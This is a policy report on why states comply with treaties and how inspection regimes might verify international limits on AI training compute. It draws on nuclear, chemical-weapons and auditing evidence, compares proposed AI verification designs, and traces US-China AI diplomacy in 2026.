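States keep most of the treaties they sign, but researchers disagree about why. Chayes and Chayes argue in *On compliance* (1993) that states generally mean to comply with treaties because they helped write them. In their view, most breaches come from vague wording, or from governments that lack the money or skills to carry out the rules. They therefore conclude that clearer rules and technical help work better than sanctions, which are expensive and rare.

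The OPCW's experience with routine declarations fits this account, since many are late or incomplete without giving inspectors any reason to doubt compliance.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with treaties with little enforcement, but dispute the conclusion that enforcement hardly matters. States may comply because most treaties require little that they would not have done anyway. A treaty that requires states to give up something valuable gives them more reason to cheat, so it needs more enforcement.

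In the inspection game, an undemanding treaty has a small G, so even weak inspections and small penalties are enough to secure compliance. Suppose the largest AI training run anyone has planned is 10^27 FLOP. Developers would all comply with a limit of 10^28 without changing their plans, while a limit of 10^26 would force them to abandon those plans. Good compliance with the first limit would be almost no evidence that developers would comply with the second.

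Both accounts seem right about some violations. Training courses would not have persuaded Syria to declare the chemical weapons it hid, and sanctions would not help a small country that lacks the staff to fill in forms. But an AI agreement mainly has to prevent secret training runs on thousands of chips, which are unlikely to happen through confusion, so the argument for enforcement is stronger in that case.

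### Selection effects

A treaty can also have a good record because the states most likely to break it stay out. Suppose 100 states can join a treaty against nuclear weapons. Twenty of them want the weapons, and each has a 30% chance of starting a programme within ten years, whether or not it joins. The other 80 have no interest. If those 80 and 5 of the 20 join, members will start 1.5 programmes on average, a rate of 1.8%, and the 15 non-members will start 4.5, a rate of 30%. Non-members appear 17 times as likely as members to start a programme, although the treaty has not changed any state's behaviour.

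The best-known dispute about selection effects concerns the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Under Article VIII of its founding treaty, a member can promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. The political scientist Beth Simmons estimated in 2000 that this promise made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had made the promise restricted payments in 26% of yearly observations, compared with 76% for other countries. But among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions had already fallen from 70% to 31% about four years before signing. The IMF urged countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions, so signing was partly a result of good behaviour.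 Von Stein used a statistical model to adjust for causes that nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy. She concluded that the promise itself had little effect on whether countries restricted payments.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) reply in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can attract willing states and also hold them to their promise later, when it becomes inconvenient. Governments may also lift restrictions in preparation for signing, in which case the treaty partly caused the earlier fall in restrictions.

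In the statistical part of their reply, Simmons and Hopkins put the revised estimate at 13 points, about half the original 27. They found that most of the difference came from changes to the model other than the correction for selection, especially how it handled the time since a country last restricted payments. With everything else held fixed, correcting for selection lowered the estimate only from 16.4 to 12.9 points for countries that had last restricted payments a year earlier. When they compared signatories with similar non-signatories, they got an effect close to the original estimate.

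Their reply makes selection look less important here, but it also shows how uncertain these estimates are. The 95% interval around the 12.9-point figure runs from −3.5 to 28.5, so it includes zero. In a later review, Simmons acknowledges that almost all studies of how treaties influence states face serious selection problems and that the available remedies are highly imperfect.

Voluntary AI commitments raise the same doubt. The companies that agree to embedded evaluators may be the ones with the least to hide, so good reports from the evaluators would not show that the commitment had changed their behavior. Researchers could learn more if regulators collected data on training runs and safety tests both from companies that join an agreement and from those that don't, starting several years before it takes effect.

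### Evidence from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In a 2016 study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for selection effects in Non-Proliferation Treaty membership. They estimated how likely each state was to join in each year, then compared members with otherwise very similar non-members. They put the chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year at 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. If the years were independent, the chance over a decade would be about 50% for a non-member and 11% for a member.

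*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this the most credible statistical answer so far, but probably not a conclusive one. Nuclear programmes are secret, so their dates are uncertain, and there are so few of them that reclassifying one or two can change a result. Of 13 quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

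A deeper problem is that governments that want a bomb have good reason to hide their interest, so researchers may match them with governments that have none. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that an unmeasured factor would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. CSIS still suspects that the question may have no statistical answer, because nobody can assign treaty membership at random. It seems reasonable to conclude that the treaty probably reduced proliferation, but not to rely on a figure as precise as 1.14%.

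These numbers also do not separate the effect of inspections from the effect of treaty membership. Nearly every member without nuclear weapons accepts comprehensive safeguards, so there are almost no such members without safeguards to compare them with. Comparing states before and after they adopt an Additional Protocol would again involve selection effects, since states with little to hide have the least reason to delay.

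The INF Treaty is a rough comparison, because its inspections ended in May 2001 while its ban on missiles continued. American intelligence officials say that Russia began developing a banned missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s, which Russia denies. If the Americans are right, Russia cheated only after the inspectors had left. But this is one case, and other things changed at about the same time. The United States left a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and Russia worried about the growing missile forces of neighbours outside the INF Treaty. Inspectors at the Votkinsk missile factory might also have missed the 9M729, because another manufacturer made it.

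### Field experiments with auditors

Experiments avoid selection effects because researchers choose at random who faces a stricter check. Nobody has run one on a treaty, but two large experiments have tested audits within countries.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many heavily polluting factories must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this system for a random half of 473 plants over two years. They made four changes:

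- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee that covered the cost of measuring.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on the accuracy of their reports.

At plants under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system reduced these false reports by 80%. Plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for them.

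Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at plants under the new one. This suggests that incentives, rather than differences in the auditors' honesty, explain the improvement. Gujarat already had rules against bias, including a limit of three consecutive years with the same client and the threat of losing certification. Yet plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as $200, which was less than the cost of taking the measurements. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each one contributed.

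Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested the effect of making an audit certain in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. Before construction started, some villages learned that government auditors would check their project, while the rest faced the usual 4% chance of an audit. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads and estimated what they had actually cost.

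Across all the villages, about 24% of the reported spending was missing. The promise of an audit reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points, but almost 20% was still missing in the villages that expected one. The auditors mostly found procedural faults that could not prove theft, and prosecutions were rare. So p in the inspection game must be the chance of finding evidence good enough to bring a penalty, which may be far lower than the chance of an inspection.

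Officials in the audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, so they may have replaced one form of corruption with another. An AI developer could make a similar substitution, for example by using more inference if its training runs were limited.

Olken also encouraged villagers to monitor the projects themselves, which had little effect on average. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), a reanalysis of the same experiment, found that villagers' monitoring had a large effect in villages without an audit and none in villages due for one. If this is right, one form of verification can weaken another. Employees of an AI company might be less willing to report a violation if they assumed that inspectors would find it.

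### What carries over to AI auditors

If AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, those auditors will have the same conflict of interest as the auditors of Gujarat's factories. A regulator could copy the Gujarat experiment by keeping a list of qualified auditors, assigning them at random, paying them from a fund that all developers pay into, and having a second team repeat some of the work.

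The small number of AI developers would weaken this system. If a Gujarat auditor falsified readings at ten plants, and each plant had an independent 20% chance of being measured again, the engineers would have an 89% chance of checking at least one of them. An AI auditor with a single client would face only a 20% chance of being checked. A regulator would therefore need to repeat a much larger share of AI audits. It might also struggle to find auditors who understand frontier models and do not work for a competitor, so companies would need a limited right to object to the auditor they were assigned.

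The Gujarat method is better suited to checking compute than to checking safety claims, because second measurements work best when there is a true value to find. If two teams count the same chips or compare the same training records, a mismatch shows that somebody made a mistake or lied. But two honest teams may disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release, which makes it hard for the regulator to reward accuracy.

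Plants in Gujarat cut their pollution under a regulator that could close them or disconnect their water and electricity. The White House accord gives nobody comparable power over AI companies. An honest audit might still influence customers, investors or insurers, but the Gujarat experiment provides no evidence about that.

### Why sovereign states are different

Nuclear inspection already has some of the features that the Gujarat experiment introduced. The IAEA pays its inspectors from a common budget and decides whom to send, although a state can reject individual inspectors. It also sends samples to laboratories in several countries, so that no single laboratory's error or bias decides the result.

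States have no regulator above them. A factory owner or village official cannot opt out of the law, but a state can announce that it is leaving a treaty, as North Korea did. A state also controls its own borders and police. The experiments involved pollution controls and small road budgets, whereas a government might think its survival depended on a weapon or an AI model. The experiments are good evidence that independent checks change behaviour when penalties are credible, but they don't show how large the effect would be on a great power.

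### How verification can help without penalties

In the inspection game, a game-theory model, verification leads to compliance only through the threat of a penalty. But some states cheat mainly because they fear that a rival is cheating, and inspections can reduce that fear.

Suppose a state values mutual compliance at 10, cheating alone at 5, mutual cheating at 0, and complying while its rival cheats at −30. Complying is the better choice if the state thinks the chance that its rival is cheating is below about 14%. If it initially puts that chance at 30%, it will cheat in self-defence. A clean report from inspectors who detect cheating 70% of the time lowers its estimate to about 11%, and the state will then comply even without the threat of a penalty.

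If the state valued being the only one to cheat at 15 instead of 5, it would cheat whatever it believed about its rival, and reassurance would be useless. Governments that hope to gain a decisive lead from AI are closer to this case, while those that see AI as a danger to everyone are closer to the case where the value is 5. How Washington and Beijing see AI may therefore matter more than how accurate the inspections are.

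Nuclear history provides some evidence for reassurance. Kaplow (2022), in the *Compliance* chapter of *Signing Away the Bomb*, argues that each year with few violations makes other members more likely to comply, while widespread cheating makes them more likely to cheat. He supports this with Japan's changing interest in nuclear weapons and with statistical tests on members' weapons programmes. Many of the objections to Fuhrmann and Lupu's study also apply to these tests.

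The same mechanism can make disclosure harmful. If inspectors reveal a violation that nobody can reverse, other members may decide to cheat too. A government that learns of such a violation through its own intelligence may prefer to keep quiet. An inspectorate with a duty to report to all parties would prevent such silence, although the parties would have to accept that some reports will damage confidence.

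#### Officials who favour compliance

Verification can also strengthen officials who want to keep the agreement. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* lists domestic politics as one of two main reasons optimists give for the treaty's success. A leader who wants nuclear weapons but inherits an inspection regime has to persuade colleagues to deceive the inspectors or expel them, and expelling them would reveal the plan. Officials who oppose a weapons programme can point to these obstacles without having to argue that the weapons themselves are a bad idea.

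A safety team at an AI company could use the same argument. If an outside evaluator will read the training logs, a manager who wants to skip a required test has to explain the omission to the evaluator as well as to colleagues. This seems plausible, but the evidence comes mostly from case studies, and people who describe their own past decisions may exaggerate how much they opposed a violation.

#### Early warning

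Peh and Park (2026) argue in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that detection is a success even when it does not prevent a violation. Their example is North Korea, where the IAEA's evidence of undeclared plutonium enabled action at the United Nations and the 1994 deal with the United States. In Iraq, by contrast, inspectors missed the secret programme, so other governments had no such opportunity to respond.

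This fairly describes what inspectors can do, but it is a lenient standard for judging the whole regime. North Korea still built nuclear weapons, and Peh and Park end their study at its withdrawal in 2003. For countries within range of those weapons, the warning's value depends on what governments achieved with the extra time.

Early warning also strengthens a rival's threat to resume its own AI work and catch up. Suppose the gain from a violation is 100 and the penalty is 90. If the violator keeps its whole lead after detection, no detection probability will deter it. If the rival's response removes half of that lead, a detection probability of 71% is enough.

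## Complete regimes proposed for AI clusters, and whether states would accept them

Researchers have combined declarations, chip registries, inspections and workload checks into complete regimes for AI clusters. Four designs show how much these can differ:

- *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, would ban large training runs worldwide.
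- Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, explain how rival states could verify rules about data centres, but leave the choice of rules to them.
- Andersson Sundén and colleagues outline a new international inspectorate built around continuous monitoring. It came out of a two-day research event in April 2026.
- Daley (August 2026), in the defence magazine War on the Rocks, describes a limited agreement under which the United States and China would warn each other of large training runs.

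| Design | What it forbids | Whom it binds | What inspectors check | What does not exist yet | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10^24 FLOP, unapproved training above 10^22 FLOP, and some research | The United States and China first, then as many states as possible | Where chips are, what they compute and what researchers work on | A record of existing chips, and the political will | Perhaps a year for a chip registry, no estimate for the rest |
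| Harack and colleagues | Whatever the parties choose | Any states that agree | Computations in data centres | Verification devices and a data centre that both sides trust | A few years, up to five |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Left open | Many states | Power, chip exports and cloud use, then suspicious sites | The monitoring network and a definition of an anomaly | No estimate |
| Daley | Large runs that a party has not declared | The United States and China | Records of chip use, compared with chip inventories | Records that prove compliance and reveal little else | No estimate |

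### How much each design would restrict

MIRI's limit is lower than the training compute of some models already in use. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Companies could keep running both but could not train another model on that scale.

A low limit also makes violations smaller and harder to find. The earlier examples used a limit of 10^26 FLOP, which takes about 32,000 H100s to reach in 90 days. About 320 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in the same time, and their servers would draw only 0.4 MW. Satellites would be almost useless for finding a cluster that size, so the treaty depends on accounting for nearly every chip. A million chips missing from the world's records, which Koopmanschap and Barten think possible, would be enough for about 3,000 such runs.

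For this reason MIRI's draft treaty does not rely on owners to register their chips. MIRI expects that China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding some. Governments would instead search for existing chips and move any group with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s outside such a facility would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only 18 days to reach 10^22. The chip limit therefore helps enforce the ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP much more than the rule that runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval.

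The draft also restricts research, probably its most controversial provision. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If that continued for five years, a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as good as one that takes 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. To prevent this, governments would ban some work on better algorithms and interview the researchers who could do it. MIRI estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of these researchers. Checking what people think about seems much harder than checking what chips compute, and the nuclear and chemical regimes provide little precedent for it.

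Daley's agreement would let both countries train any model they liked, provided they declared large training runs in advance and accepted monitoring. A country would gain only surprise from a secret run, so it should be less tempted to cheat than under a ban. The agreement would also achieve less than a ban, because it would not stop developers from training dangerous models they had properly declared.

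Daley thinks such a bargain is plausible only if neither side expects a temporary lead to become permanent. A country that is behind would welcome the warning, but one that is ahead and expects to win outright would give up part of its advantage and get nothing in return.

The designs also differ in which countries would be in charge. Under MIRI's proposal, the United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council, and neither could outvote the other, so the veto problem would return. Andersson Sundén and colleagues prefer an organisation like the OPCW, with many members and close links to industry. Its findings would be harder to dismiss as one rival's accusations, but the United States and China, which have the most chips, would have to accept judgments by countries with few.

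### What is missing and how long it would take

Harack and colleagues give the clearest estimate of how soon states could verify such agreements. They judge that states could not verify rules about computation in data centres today, but could after five years of serious effort. They rate an agreement to detect and respond to AI emergencies as "maybe" verifiable after the same effort. States could already verify a promise to pool resources for a shared project, because each state's contribution would be visible in the project itself.

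Under their scheme, each data centre would get simple devices built only for verification. The parties would also set up one data centre that both sides had examined, where they could run checks on confidential data. That centre resembles the closed facility described earlier for re-running samples.

Harack and colleagues' five-year estimate is more convincing because they assume that developers can spread training over small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that the rules must also cover military and intelligence work, all of which are pessimistic assumptions. But the estimate is still their judgment, and nobody has tested it by building the system. Several cycles of AI progress would also pass while engineers built the equipment.

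Parts of the Uppsala design by Andersson Sundén and colleagues could start sooner. Its monitoring network would collect electricity data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use and measurements that operators volunteer. Much of this information already exists, but it reveals little about what chips are computing, and a violator would not volunteer measurements that exposed it. The network is modelled on the nuclear test-ban system, which has about 300 of its 337 planned facilities running thirty years after countries signed the treaty. An AI network would need less construction in remote places, but it would need the host government to supply honest electricity data.

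Andersson Sundén and colleagues also suggest that a treaty with many members include a promise not to interfere with other states' satellites and other sensors, which would place little burden on states. In their data, all ten such promises, and all seven bans on concealment, came from bilateral treaties.

Baker concluded in his 2023 study of nuclear verification that the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements would shrink to a level that nuclear negotiators had managed, but only if governments made the early preparations described above. If they wait for a crisis before starting, the agreement they want then may be several years away.

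### Switching clusters off in the meantime

Governments that wanted a halt before workload checks were ready could switch clusters off. Inspectors can easily verify that a site is idle by reading the power meter, sealing the switches and checking overhead thermal images, without learning anything about any model.

A complete shutdown of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted would cost about $970 million a day, or $354 billion a year, if each chip rented for $2 an hour, the rate used earlier for an H100. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fitting secure enclosures to existing chips would take two to three years, and a shutdown of that length would cost between $700 billion and $1.1 trillion. This figure is rough because chips vary in price, and it leaves out the losses of customers who depend on AI services.

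A partial shutdown that cut only the fast links between groups of chips would be much cheaper, because most inference could continue. If training uses 10 to 20% of computing power, as older estimates from Nvidia and Amazon imply, the lost rental value would be about $35 billion to $70 billion a year. Training's share may be higher now.

A government could also switch its clusters back on within hours, so a shutdown does not lengthen breakout time much. In its draft treaty, MIRI considers the more drastic step of dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. MIRI decided against this step so that existing AI models could still be used.

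### Why rivals so rarely accept inspection

Even a technically perfect regime needs states that will accept it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though mutual limits could save them money and preserve the balance of power. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, but inspections could remove that fear. Coe and Vaynman argue that the access inspectors need often reveals other information that would help the inspecting state win a war.

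Their model has one state that may arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out a discount for the future, a deal can work with only satellites and spies if

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total value the deal adds for both sides, G is how much more the cheater gains by succeeding than by being caught, and k is the cost of the attempt.

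Suppose S is 30, G is 60 and the cost is negligible. If a weapon takes three years on average, λ is 1/36 a month, and a 3% monthly chance of detection is enough. If it takes three months, λ is 1/3, and the monthly chance has to be 50%. Short projects, such as a 90-day training run, therefore need much better detection, which probably means letting inspectors in.

Inspectors make cheating less tempting, so the inspected state can accept a smaller share of the deal's benefits. But if they learn where to strike, the inspecting state could gain more by breaking the deal, so it will demand a larger share to keep it. Suppose the two sides have benefits worth 100 to divide:

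| Monitoring | Least the inspected state will accept | Least the inspecting state will accept | Total | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies only | 70 | 40 | 110 | No |
| Inspections that reveal little else | 45 | 45 | 90 | Yes |
| Inspections that reveal weaknesses | 45 | 60 | 105 | No |

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three sets of cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even when it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, and the most successful agreement covered only large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most superpower agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

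The argument is persuasive, but it would become circular if every treaty with inspections counted as proof that exposure was mild, because then no treaty could count against the theory. Coe and Vaynman reduce this problem by using documents in which officials discussed the risk at the time. But officials may have complained about spying when they really disliked the treaty's limits, and it is not always possible to tell from the documents.

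### Where AI clusters fall

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies worsen the trade-off between giving inspectors access and protecting secrets. They classify 24 military technologies by distinguishability (how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use) and integration (how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology). Inspectors need more access when outsiders cannot tell the uses apart, and that access reveals more secrets when the technology is widely used.

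| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: inspections reveal too much, but states may not need them |
| Military use is hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: states need intrusive inspections but can accept them | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

AI clusters seem to belong to the last group, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". An operator can turn a civilian cluster to military work by loading different software, and the same chips may serve customers, laboratories and intelligence agencies. Daley is slightly more hopeful and places clusters between missile silos and biotechnology, because the building is large and visible but the work inside is ambiguous.

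Negotiators can move AI out of the worst position by choosing a rule that limits every large training run, whatever its purpose. Inspectors then would not need to separate military from civilian work. They would only have to tell training from inference, which power sensors can do fairly well in laboratory tests. Both MIRI's ban and Daley's declarations have this advantage.

Governments could also reduce integration by keeping military work in separate buildings. Harack and colleagues recommend placing AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites. Separation would cost money and work badly for military programmes that rent commercial computing power.

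The 24 technologies are divided into four groups, so each pattern rests on only a few cases. Vaynman and Volpe also say that technology is one influence among several. The "dead zone" is a reason to expect difficult negotiations over AI, but it does not show that they must fail.

### Whether filtered monitoring solves the problem

Daley proposes a test called filterability. It requires monitoring equipment to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side to be able to confirm what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore unrelated information they saw would not be enough.

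Several of the methods described earlier limit what they reveal. Hashes hide the data they represent, a closed facility can report only whether two outputs match, and power sensors still work when they keep one reading in 256. Filtering information in these ways could therefore protect a model's weights. Daley calls it conjecture that this protection would hold against a determined state, and no test has yet shown that it would.

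What a rival can infer from the permitted answers is harder to filter. Suppose inspectors tell both governments once a day whether each of a country's 200 clusters is training. That produces 73,000 yes-or-no answers a year. From these, a rival could work out when each laboratory starts its runs, how often they fail and how quickly the country could gather computing power in a crisis. Monthly answers would reveal less, but a 90-day run could be a third finished before the rival learned of it. Daley adds that a rival could store the answers and analyse them later with better AI.

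A jointly run secretariat could keep the answers confidential and report only failures, so an honest country would reveal almost nothing to its rival. The two governments would have to trust the secretariat's staff and computers, and accept the absence of a reported failure as evidence of compliance.

That last condition could be the hardest to meet in domestic politics. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on underground nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They also disagreed about procedures, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept. Opponents of an AI agreement could always say that the filtered evidence left too much doubt, and every extra check they won would expose more of the information that the filtering was meant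 to protect.

Some information is less sensitive than governments may assume. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that most leading companies in both countries already understand general industry figures on computing power, data and capabilities, so sharing them would be unlikely to change the balance between the two. This seems right for national totals but less convincing for a particular laboratory's schedule or a military site's capacity.

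### Declared sites as targets

Filtering cannot hide a cluster's location, because inspectors have to know where it is. Coe and Vaynman's model includes the danger that inspectors may gather intelligence for limited strikes. Iran now complains of the same danger at its nuclear sites.

Declaring the largest clusters would reveal little that an attacker cannot already see. Epoch AI has used satellite images and public records to locate sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. It would be riskier to declare small or military sites that are still unknown, or to disclose details such as which transformers a building could not run without.

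MIRI's plan to gather chips into monitored facilities would increase this risk. If a country moved its chips from 200 sites of equal size to 20, an enemy that could destroy 20 sites would eliminate all of its AI computing power rather than a tenth. The draft treaty also lets members disrupt a forbidden project by means other than sanctions, so a member would be giving its rivals the locations they would need to act against it if they ever accused it of a violation. A ban on attacking declared sites, like the one between India and Pakistan, could reassure members, but it would conflict with the treaty's permission to disrupt projects unless the treaty limited force to undeclared sites.

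The risk is smaller in one respect than with nuclear material, because a country can store copies of its models elsewhere. An attack on a cluster would destroy computing capacity but not necessarily the models already trained there.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Official talks have not reached any of these questions. Beijing announced an AI dialogue as an outcome of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Washington had not issued a matching statement when the paper was written.

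On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China alert each other to serious AI incidents. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Xi visited the White House later that month. According to the American account, the two sides would create an incident channel and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI. The Chinese account referred to continuing a dialogue on AI and keeping AI under human control. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes both accounts and notes that neither the dialogue nor the channel includes verification or enforcement.

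In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that at the next meeting he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A few days later the incident channel was still not working. Senior officials mostly contacted each other directly, according to Reuters sources cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

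Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency said only that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance with the agreement.

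The subject they chose is also one of the hardest to verify. Harack and colleagues judge that rules for AI-enabled weapons have very limited verifiability today and would still have limited verifiability after five years of work. An inspector could count the chips in a data centre, but could hardly prove that an officer had really considered a machine's recommendation before approving it.

As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China has publicly committed to any limit on AI training, or to verification of any limit on AI. A fourth meeting between Trump and Xi was expected at the G20 summit in Miami that month.

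### Resistance to slowing down

The United States and China still treat AI mainly as a race. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States "must stay ahead", and three days before the meeting the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development". Beijing would also have reason to see a training freeze as a way to preserve the American lead.

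*Bessent*, an Epoch Times article (Frudd, 2026), quotes Trump as saying that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they destroy trillions of dollars of value. But at the summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation". An international inspectorate with access to American data centres would be hard to reconcile with that position.

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, in the newsletter amodo, reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive called for pacing in his September essay, and OpenAI's chief executive matched his promise to admit outside evaluators. These calls weaken the claim that industry would oppose every limit. But they do not bind the US or Chinese government,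 and a company that is ahead may find a coordinated slowdown easier to support than one that is behind.

All four verification designs rely on a national authority that knows what its own companies are doing, but neither the US nor China is well prepared to run even a simple notification system. A commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, points out that no US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents. The main American testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. China has more power over its companies but divides it among several agencies, and many of its best technical experts work at institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models.

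US and Chinese researchers are working together on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares verification through oversight, technical proof and computing infrastructure. It says that finding arrangements both sides can accept will take further research and testing with the authorities. Such work gives negotiators a starting point but does not commit either government.

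Of the four designs, Daley's is closest to current diplomacy because, like the incident channel, it is meant to provide warning. Moving from the channel to Daley's agreement would still be a large step. The channel relies on a government to report an incident after it happens, while the agreement would require a declaration before each large run and let a joint secretariat check it. MIRI also proposes starting with transparency and building up to its full treaty in stages.

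The Cold War offers a slow precedent for that sequence. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their crisis hotline in 1963 but did not agree to inspect each other's missile sites until 1987. The political scientist Jane Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make rivals more willing to agree, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. The 1987 treaty came two years after Mikhail Gorbachev took power.
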